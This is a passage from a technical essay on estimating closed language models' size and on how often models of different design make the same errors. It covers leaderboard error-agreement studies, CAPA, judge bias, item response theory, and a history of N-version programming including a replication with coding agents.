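| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5T | 1.1T to 11.2T | Not disclosed |
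| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0T | 943B to 9.6T | Not disclosed |
| Grok-4 | 2.0T | 619B to 6.3T | 3T, according to Musk |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.4T | 451B to 4.6T | 1.02T |
| Hy3-preview | 1.4T | 433B to 4.4T | 295B |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 705B | 220B to 2.3T | 310B |
| MiniMax M3 | 313B | 98B to 1.0T | 428B |

Three of the four released models fall inside their ranges, as does Grok-4 if Musk was right. The estimate for Tencent's Hy3-preview is almost five times too high. The method can probably distinguish a 100-billion-parameter model from a 3-trillion one, but the ranges for the first four models overlap so much that their order is unreliable.

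The figures for the largest models are also extrapolations, because Li had hardly any open models above a trillion parameters to fit the line. The first version of the paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that Li's code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. They also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After correcting both problems, they got 1.5 trillion, with a range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They didn't believe that number either, and presented it as a sign that the method was fragile.

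Li agreed, replying that "no single point estimate is honest", and later switched to a simpler scoring rule that gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion. Several rules fit the open models almost equally well, but their estimates for the closed models differ by a factor of two or three, so we can't tell from the open models which rule is right.

A model's score also depends on whether it reasons before answering and how often it refuses to answer. DeepSeek V4-Pro gained 17.3 points when Li let it reason first. On Li's line, that gain corresponds to a model about twelve times as large, though the weights were the same. Refusals lower the score. Without reasoning, Li's estimate was about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li doubts that Anthropic shrank the model and points out that the later versions decline to answer much more often.

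*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall depends on how common a topic is in the training text as well as on the number of parameters, so a model trained on more academic papers would look bigger than it is. A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts tested and 99.5% of the popular ones, but the gap between rare and popular facts was far wider when the model had to recall them without reasoning first.

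### Shared wrong answers as a sign of ancestry

Li also measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer about the rare facts. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, which is consistent with two products built on the same weights. The median for pairs of models from different companies was zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 matched less than 10% of the time, so OpenAI may have retrained the model or changed it heavily between the two.

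That makes version numbers a poor guide to how closely two closed models are related. But some of these comparisons rest on only about a dozen shared errors, and Li can't verify any of them for closed models. A low match doesn't indicate a new architecture, since a lab can retrain the same design from scratch.

Differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap between this zero and the roughly 60% that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard. Two models that don't know a founding year have hundreds of plausible years to choose from, while a multiple-choice question leaves only a few wrong options.

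### The GPT-4 leaks

The most detailed account of any closed flagship model is a leak about GPT-4. In June 2023, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each. The following month, SemiAnalysis reported that the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and 55 billion parameters shared by all tokens. Each token supposedly used two experts.

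The parameter counts roughly agree. Sixteen experts and the shared part add up to 1.83 trillion, and Hotz's eight parts add up to 1.76 trillion. In March 2024 NVIDIA used a "GPT-MoE-1.8T" as an example in a presentation, which many people took as confirmation, though NVIDIA didn't identify it as GPT-4. OpenAI has never confirmed any of this. The agreement is less convincing because the accounts could all come from one person.

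Li's test provides a weak, separate check on the leaked figure. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, almost the same as GPT-5.1, which Li estimates has between 198 billion and 2 trillion parameters. The leaked figure is near the top of that range. The older argument that GPT-4's varying answers revealed its routing adds very little evidence, since dense models' answers vary too.

GPT-4 was probably an MoE model of roughly the leaked size. But the leak describes a model from early 2023, before DeepSeek introduced MLA and before anyone had released a large hybrid model, so it cannot be used to infer what attention layers GPT-6.2 Astra has.

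### What stays hidden

These methods all concern size, width or routing, and none identifies the type of attention. Open-weight models now differ most in their attention, and it seems to be the part of the design most likely to affect errors. Outsiders currently can't tell whether Claude Fable 5.2 has fixed-memory layers, whether GPT-6.2 Astra attends to all of a long document or only a selection, or whether either model runs some layers twice.

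Better speed measurements might not reveal a closed model's architecture, because quite different designs can need similar amounts of cache per token. Suppose someone inferred from a service's slowdown on long texts that its cache grows by about 10 KiB per token. Three known designs come close to that figure. DeepSeek V4-Pro's compressed attention needs 9.6 KiB. Ant Group's 560-billion-parameter hybrid, with seven fixed-memory layers for each attention layer, needs 10.1 KiB. ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which combines heavy compression with sparse attention, needs 8.5 KiB.

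Testing a closed model for the characteristic mistakes of each design is more promising in principle, but the known signs are faint. Models without any attention did poorly on the phone-book task, but the hybrid did not. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid differed in the probabilities they gave particular tokens, and this could be attributed to architecture only because the two models had nearly the same training data. A similar difference between Claude and GPT could just as easily come from the data or the post-training.

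## Whether released models of different design err together

People who can't inspect a closed model can still compare its answers with another model's. Some public leaderboards make this easy by publishing every model's answer to every question. But released models differ in training data, size and post-training as well as in design, so measuring how often they err together is much easier than finding out why.

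### Agreement on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues made one of the largest comparisons of this kind. They took the answers of 349 models from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 71 models from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and calculated error agreement for every pair of models.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
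| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Mean error agreement | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Rate for random wrong answers | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Agreement was therefore more than three times the random rate on Hugging Face and almost twice the random rate on HELM. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how a pair's error agreement varied with the two models' features. These are the main results for Hugging Face, with the sum of three regression terms in the last row.

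| Feature | Change in error agreement |
|---|---|
| Same base architecture | +0.076 |
| Same company | +0.066 |
| First model is an MoE model | +0.0006 (not significant) |
| Second model is an MoE model | +0.0053 (not significant) |
| Difference in size greater by one standard deviation | −0.022 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 |

For two average dense models from the same company with the same architecture, the regression predicts an agreement of 0.540. When both company and architecture differ, it predicts 0.398, so about two-thirds of the agreement above the random rate remains.

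On HELM, accuracy mattered more for predicted agreement than whether two models came from the same company. Two models from different companies had a predicted agreement of 0.74 if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 0.52 if both were one standard deviation less accurate. Coming from the same company added only 0.022.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The two services may have run nearly the same weights, though a mistake in the leaderboard's records could also explain the match.

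### What the architecture label covers

The architecture term is based on the name of the software class that loads each model, so it isn't direct evidence that design matters. LlamaForCausalLM covers Meta's Llama 3.1, the Falcon3 transformers, Yi 1.5 and an older DeepSeek model, which four developers trained separately. Qwen2ForCausalLM mostly covers Alibaba's Qwen models and the many versions that others fine-tuned from them.

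Those fine-tunes probably account for much of the 0.076. Fine-tunes of the same model start from the same weights, so they would share many errors whatever kind of layers they had. Kim and colleagues included at most five models from each individual fine-tuner, but dozens of people had fine-tuned the same few Qwen and Llama models.

The label also misses differences in design. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE has the same label as the dense Phi-3 models. One version of InternLM2.5 has Llama's label because someone converted it to Llama's format, while the original has its own label. Only one of the 349 models, Falcon3 Mamba 7B, has fixed-memory layers instead of attention, so the regression can't show the effect of replacing attention.

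The MoE terms have a different problem because none of them indicates whether the two models differ in type. Each indicates only whether a single model is an MoE model. Suppose half of all models were MoE models, and error agreement was 0.5 between models of the same type but 0.4 between a dense and an MoE model. The MoE terms would be zero, even though mixing the types lowered agreement.

The near-zero terms are more informative in this dataset than that example suggests. Judging by their names and labels, only about eight of the 349 models are MoE, so about 2,700 pairs combine an MoE model with a dense one, and fewer than 30 combine two MoE models. If mixed pairs agreed much less than dense pairs, the terms should have been negative. The near-zero terms are therefore evidence that routing has little effect on which wrong answers a model gives, but only mild evidence, because there are so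 few MoE models and at least two of them seem to be dense models joined together. The standard errors are probably also too small, since each model appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs.

### CAPA

Error agreement ignores the questions that only one model misses. CAPA, which Goel and colleagues based on error consistency, includes every question. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the two models' probabilities for option o. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and let m be the number of options. Then

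observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), where the sum runs over the options

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(m − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed value is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The expected value is what that chance would be if the models were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

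When only the final answers are available, CAPA assigns each chosen option a probability of 1. The earlier pair of models each missed 10 of 100 questions, including five that both missed. With four options per question, CAPA is 0.46 if the models gave the same wrong answer on all five, 0.41 if they did so on four, and 0.20 if they did so on none. Error consistency is 0.44 in all three cases.

When CAPA is computed from full probabilities, it also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong options 0.2 on every question. Its observed and expected agreement with an exact copy of itself are both 0.28, so CAPA is zero. If the model instead gave all its probability to one option each time and was right on 40% of questions, CAPA would be 1. A low CAPA between two unsure models therefore doesn't mean that their errors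 are independent.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. On both MMLU-Pro and BBH, average CAPA rose with accuracy. More accurate models may be more confident, which could explain part of the rise, but Goel and colleagues report that other similarity measures gave consistent trends.

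The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data. If so, some of the shared errors come from post-training, which can make two models more alike without changing their layers.

### Why better models might seem to err alike

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which would make strong models less useful for checking each other. But the questions could produce the same pattern even if the models had nothing in common.

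Difficulty is one possible cause. Item response theory, a standard way of analyzing exams, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, two models will therefore miss more of the same questions than their overall accuracy predicts, even though neither model's answer to a given question depends on the other's. The earlier example of a half-easy test shows this effect.

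*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) applied this idea to answers from the same two leaderboards, using 451 mostly open-weight models for one of them. Once its baseline allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the excess correlation between models became much weaker, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. The result also depended on which models the analysis included, because it estimates each question's difficulty from those models' answers.

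Goel and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that difficulty explains the trend. They sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest ones. The two results may be compatible, because item response theory deals with whether an answer is right, while CAPA also counts which wrong option a model chose. Difficulty could explain why two models miss the same question without explaining why they choose the same wrong option.

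The wording of the options might explain that part. Suppose weak models choose evenly among three wrong options, so two of them agree on a third of their joint errors. Stronger models might rule out two of the options more often, choosing the most tempting one in 80% of their errors and each of the others in 10%. Two such models would agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of their joint errors, even if they had learned from entirely different text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct.

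Faulty answer keys have an even larger effect on strong models. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models err independently. If each model knows 70% of the answers, their error agreement is about 0.38, not far above the random rate. If each knows 95%, it is about 0.87, because on most of the questions where both are marked wrong, both gave the right answer.

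Some tests that researchers use have errors in their answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites earlier work that found enough wrong labels in MMLU to change the ranking of models, and both of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards draw on MMLU. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, a public version of the HELM answers, includes a question about election law that all 71 models missed. Five of the six answers it displays are B, but the answer key lists D. The models may share a misunderstanding of the law, or the key may be wrong.

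Questions that every model misses are a natural place to look for wrong answer keys. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested its twelve main models on 3,076 medical questions and flagged any question that all twelve missed and on which at least eight chose the same option. The flag alone doesn't show whether the key is wrong or the models share a misconception, since either would produce the same pattern of answers.

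The testing procedure can create shared errors too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. This preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining structure was barely significant and came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. A strong split between designs should have shown up as another pattern, but 24 models may be too few to reveal a weak split.

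These explanations don't rule out shared training text. The strongest models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study could reconstruct about one question in four from the answer options alone. This suggests that several companies' models were trained on the same exam questions, though a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options. A false claim that the models had all learned from the web would be harder to detect this way.

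*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) may have found beliefs of that kind. It asked models from four companies about the features of 300 writing systems. Across 12,000 answers, all four models tended to err in the same direction on the same features. The study attributes this to the web text they all learned from. That is plausible for obscure scripts, since the web contains little about them, but the study couldn't vary the training text to check.

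Two models can also make the same mistake in reasoning. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models estimated how strongly each of several variables would affect an outcome in a statistical analysis. Claude Opus 4.7's errors correlated at 0.96 and 0.97 with those of two Gemini models, nearly matching the 0.99 between the Gemini models. On the real datasets, much of the overlap came from confusing a variable's overall association with the outcome and its effect when the other variables stay fixed. Removing that component lowered the correlations on those datasets, but on a randomized test they persisted after the same correction. The correlations are based on only 34 estimates per model.

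Some of the apparent convergence among better models is therefore probably an artifact of hard questions, tempting wrong options and incorrect answer keys. It is unclear how much, because no single study seems to have corrected for all three. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models used as judges stayed correlated after adjusting for difficulty, which suggests that some of the convergence is real.

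### Mamba and hybrid models among transformers

Goel and colleagues made one comparison directly relevant to architecture. They calculated CAPA between Falcon3 Mamba 7B, which has no attention layers, and three transformers of similar size: Falcon3 7B from the same developer, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They chose the last two because their accuracy was within 5% of the Mamba model's.

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
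|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.0619 | 0.1111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama | 0.0167 | 0.0665 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.0105 | 0.0582 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama | 0.0422 | 0.1730 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.0235 | 0.1584 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The results for base models support this, since the two Falcon models have different layers but were more alike than any pair from different developers. Among the instruction-tuned models, however, the Falcon transformer was more similar to Llama and Mistral than to the Mamba model from its own developer, which counts against the conclusion.

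In all four comparisons, the Mamba model was also less similar to Llama and Mistral than the Falcon transformer was. After instruction tuning, the gap was about 0.1. One would expect this if fixed-memory layers made some errors different, so the table supports that view more than Goel and colleagues' summary suggests.

Differences in accuracy could explain part of the gap. In Kim and colleagues' list, the instruction-tuned Falcon transformer scored 41% on Hugging Face's questions, the Mamba model 34% and Llama 37%. More accurate models tend to have higher CAPA, so the Falcon transformer would probably look more similar to the others even if architecture had no effect. Differences in confidence could also contribute. The comparison covers only one Mamba model, in two versions, with no second training run to show how much CAPA varies by chance.

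HELM includes three hybrids, AI21's Jamba-Instruct, Jamba 1.5 Mini and Jamba 1.5 Large, but Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM had no architecture term. Their totals still imply that most of the 204 pairs combining a Jamba model with one of the other 68 models agreed on errors more often than chance. Only about 62 of all 2,485 HELM pairs had error agreement at or below the random rate, which leaves at least about 142 of the 204 above it. Stanford AIMS Lab has published the answers, so researchers could compare Jamba 1.5 Large, which scored 78.2%, with Llama 3 70B and other models of similar accuracy.

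The medical study included an even wider range of designs. Its twelve main models included DeepSeek V4-Pro, with compressed attention; Qwen3.5 9B, from Alibaba's hybrid series; gpt-oss-20b, with sliding windows; and Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with full attention. But Nananukul and Kejriwal compared the models by size, not by design.

No study from 2026 appears to have sorted released models into dense, MoE, hybrid and diffusion groups and compared their wrong answers within and between the groups. The models needed for this are available, and most have open weights.

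### Measuring difference by compression

Another approach is to ignore labels and infer from two models' writing how differently they work. Ross Tieman and Evan Markou did this in September 2026 in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much a compression program could save by compressing two models' responses together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, the distance between two texts is

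distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where xy is the two texts joined together. Suppose two responses compress to 600 and 500 bytes separately. If they take up 800 bytes together, the distance is (800 − 500)/600 = 0.5. If they share more phrases and patterns and take up only 650, it is 0.25.

Two texts can also seem similar just because they use the same characters at similar rates. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of each response, which keeps those rates but destroys the order, and measured the distances again. They then predicted the original distances from the shuffled ones and kept the part left unexplained.

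They then tested whether this remaining difference predicted shared failures on ten other benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, correcting for how often the other 36 models chose that answer. This correction accounts for tempting options better than a uniform random rate does, although errors in the answer key would still affect both sides of the comparison.

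Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. The partial rank correlation between the two, adjusted for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their responses, averaged −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The strongest correlation was −0.452, on Humanity's Last Exam.

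A correlation of −0.216 is modest, corresponding to about 5% of the variation in rank that the other factors leave unexplained. The contrast between extremes is larger. Average chance-corrected agreement was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. The same comparison for similarity in meaning showed almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

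The result also depends heavily on the shuffling step. After adjustment for accuracy, the original compression distance had a correlation of +0.101 with shared failure, so models further apart by that measure failed together slightly more often. Tieman and Markou argue that character frequencies obscure the relevant differences. Their explanation is reasonable, but the finding needs to be tested on new models because the correction changed its sign.

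None of this identifies architecture as the cause. The measure could reflect a model's weights, post-training, instructions or sampling settings, and Tieman and Markou say it doesn't recover the computation inside a model. Two models with identical layers could write very differently after different post-training. The study also didn't test whether models that write differently make better decisions as a group. The method does have a practical advantage for someone choosing a reviewer for a closed model, because it needs only samples of text.

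### Models that judge or train other models

Shared errors affect any system in which one model evaluates another. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflate the scores of models weaker than themselves. A judge that uses its own answers as the key also lowers the scores of stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer is wrong. Such a judge therefore tends to make the models it evaluates look closer to its own level than they are.

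In a more realistic test, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B rated 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order.

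Across all nine judges, a judge's scores correlated with its CAPA similarity to the models it judged at 0.84 on average. Accuracy explains some of this, since better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble strong judges. Adjusting for accuracy left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. A judge from another company can therefore still be biased toward a model that makes similar mistakes.

All nine judges were dense autoregressive transformers. If the bias depends on CAPA, a judge like Falcon3 Mamba, which has lower CAPA with Llama, might score Llama's mistakes less leniently than a transformer would. But it might also be a worse judge, and nobody seems to have tested this.

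Kim and colleagues also studied resume screening, where a shared error can keep someone from getting a job. They had 20 models rate 60 resumes for 30 jobs and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some applicants may have been poor candidates for the job, so the difference can't all be attributed to error.

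Differences between models also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 points on average, from 75.1%. They gained more on tasks where the two models in a pair had made less similar mistakes at the start. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

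The larger model evidently gained some knowledge that only the smaller one had. To test this, Goel and colleagues also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers. On test questions that this copy missed but the smaller model got right, the larger model trained by the smaller one was right 42.2% of the time. On questions that both missed, it was right only about 12% of the time, roughly what random variation between training runs would produce. A weaker model can therefore correct a stronger one, provided it has knowledge that the stronger one lacks.

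## What N-version programming teaches about partial independence

Two language models from different companies usually share some errors but not all. Engineers who build aircraft and railway systems faced the same problem decades ago with ordinary computer programs, and worked out how much a second or third program helps when its errors are only partly independent. Most of their mathematics applies to any system that answers questions and sometimes gets them wrong, including language models.

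### Separate teams and a vote

Running one program on three computers protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the program, because all three copies contain it. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams each write their own version of the program from one specification, without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a voting program outputs the answer most versions give.

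If each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs, and their failures are independent, the vote fails when at least two versions fail at once:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each version failed on one input in a thousand, a vote among them would fail on about three in a million. Avizienis hoped that such gains would let developers save money by building reliable systems from versions they had tested less.

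N-version programming was in use by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. Swedish State Railways had two programs for the signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Yet no experiment had properly tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

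### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson ran that test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking simulated radar data against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

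Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They used different tests for each version so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

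The excess varied enormously from pair to pair. The last column below multiplies the two versions' failure rates.

| Virginia version | Irvine version | Joint failures | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8 (323 failures) | No. 20 (936 failures) | 323 | 0.3 |
| No. 3 (2,297 failures) | No. 20 (936 failures) | 325 | 2.1 |
| No. 3 (2,297 failures) | No. 22 (9,656 failures) | 52 | 22 |
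| No. 6 (1,149 failures) | No. 22 (9,656 failures) | 15 | 11 |
| No. 3 (2,297 failures) | No. 24 (260 failures) | 0 | 0.6 |

Version 20 failed on every input that made version 8 fail, although their programmers worked on opposite sides of the country. The failures of versions 6 and 22 were close to independent.

Some of the joint failures came from the same misunderstanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. But a shared misunderstanding didn't always lead to shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results when precision is limited. Each of their versions failed between 71 and 206 times because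 of this, but the fault made versions fail together on only eight inputs.

### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and three former students objected strongly, and Knight and Leveson answered them in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that students had written the programs casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams used six programming languages and removed 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical.

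Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The programmers had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests. The UCLA specification was longer, at 64 pages, largely because it prescribed algorithms, and prescribing them would have made the versions more alike.

Their best argument was that the UCLA team had counted identical faults rather than joint failures. Many joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA team had never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group did test this, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

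Knight and Leveson clearly had the better case on independence. Their critics fairly objected to the use of small programs written by students, but that objection applied equally to the critics' own experiments.

They had not claimed that voting was useless, though. The average group of three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, roughly 17 times less often than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed more than 600 times less often. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

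### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on it. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The overall rate of joint failure is therefore the average of θ² over all the inputs. If μ is the average of θ, the variance of θ is

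Var(θ) = average of (θ − μ)² = (average of θ²) − μ²

and rearranging gives

joint failure rate = μ² + Var(θ)

If versions failed independently, the chance that two fail together would be μ² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any unevenness in difficulty makes versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams share no textbooks or habits. In the half-easy test described earlier, the variance adds 0.01, so two models both miss 2% of the questions instead of 1%.

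If 90% of a program's inputs have a difficulty θ of 0.001 and 10% have a difficulty of 0.1, the average difficulty is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, and its square is 0.000119. The average of θ² is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001001, about 8.4 times as large. Applying the voting formula to each kind of input separately and then averaging the results gives the failure rate of a vote.

| Event | If failures were independent | With uneven difficulty |
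|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Two versions both fail | 0.012% | 0.100% |
| A vote of three fails | 0.035% | 0.280% |
| A vote of five fails | 0.0013% | 0.086% |

Three-way voting cuts failures about 3.9-fold, compared with 31-fold if the versions failed independently. The gain is smaller because 92% of a version's failures happen on the hard inputs. When one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the chance that a second version also fails on it rises from 1.1% to 9.2%.

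The vote fails eight times as often as it would if these two versions were independent, even though their error consistency is only 0.08, which looks close to independence. Low error consistency is therefore not enough to show that voting will work well for systems that are right nearly all the time.

Very reliable programs need even more versions to make up for joint failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and the goal is less than one failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but it takes 17 when some inputs are harder than others.

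Voting can also make failures more likely. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority vote of three chosen at random fails on it 65% of the time, and the failure rate approaches 100% as more versions are added. A misconception that most language models share would affect a vote among them in the same way.

The formula gives an average over pairs drawn at random, so a particular pair may do much better or worse, as the Virginia and Irvine programs did. Littlewood and colleagues also note that engineers can rarely measure θ, since that would take many independently written programs. Language models are easier to study in this respect because public leaderboards record the answers of hundreds of models to the same questions, although those models are hardly an independent sample.

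### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a project manager requires different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

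joint failure rate = average of θ_A·θ_B = μ_A·μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, which makes joint failures rarer than they would be under independence.

In the numerical example, each method has a difficulty of 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0.001 on the rest, but the tenth may differ between the two methods.

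| Share of method A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures relative to independence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.4 times |
| 50% | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 1.0 times |
| 0% | 0.18 times |

Two architectures can count as two methods in this sense, but the second helps only if different questions are hard for it. A difference in layer design doesn't matter in itself.

As the comparison of Mamba-2 with a transformer suggested, a second model that only adds mistakes of its own is no better as a reviewer, even if it looks more independent. For example, method B might fail as often as method A on all of A's hard inputs, and also fail 10% of the time on another tenth of the inputs. The ratio of joint failures to the rate that independence predicts would then fall from 8.4 to 4.5, but only because B's extra failures raise the predicted rate. The two Olmo models came closer to the useful pattern,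 since the hybrid was better at recalling who did what and the transformer was better at closing brackets.

Someone who doesn't know which of two designs is better has one general reason to prefer a mixed pair. On average, it will have no more joint failures than two versions of the same design chosen at random, because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so the average of θ_A·θ_B is never larger than the mean of the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². But two copies of the better design, trained separately, may still have fewer joint failures than the mixed pair.

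Finding methods that differ in the right way is hard. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) reviewed the practices engineers had used or recommended for this and concluded that what was known did not support any strong general recommendation.

### The missile program, written by coding agents

Cost was always a major obstacle to N-version programming, because three versions cost roughly three times as much as one. Language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people have started experimenting with many versions again (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026).

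Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment by giving the original specification to five AI coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). They tested 69 combinations of agent, underlying model and programming language (Pascal, Python or Rust), and 48 of these produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. They then ran all 48 programs on the same million random inputs.

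Twenty-seven of these programs never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if versions failed independently. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

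Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions.

| | Single versions | Votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting did help, but less than the averages suggest, because much of the improvement comes from outvoting the worst version. That version accounts for 56% of all the failures, and without it the average single version fails about 173 times.

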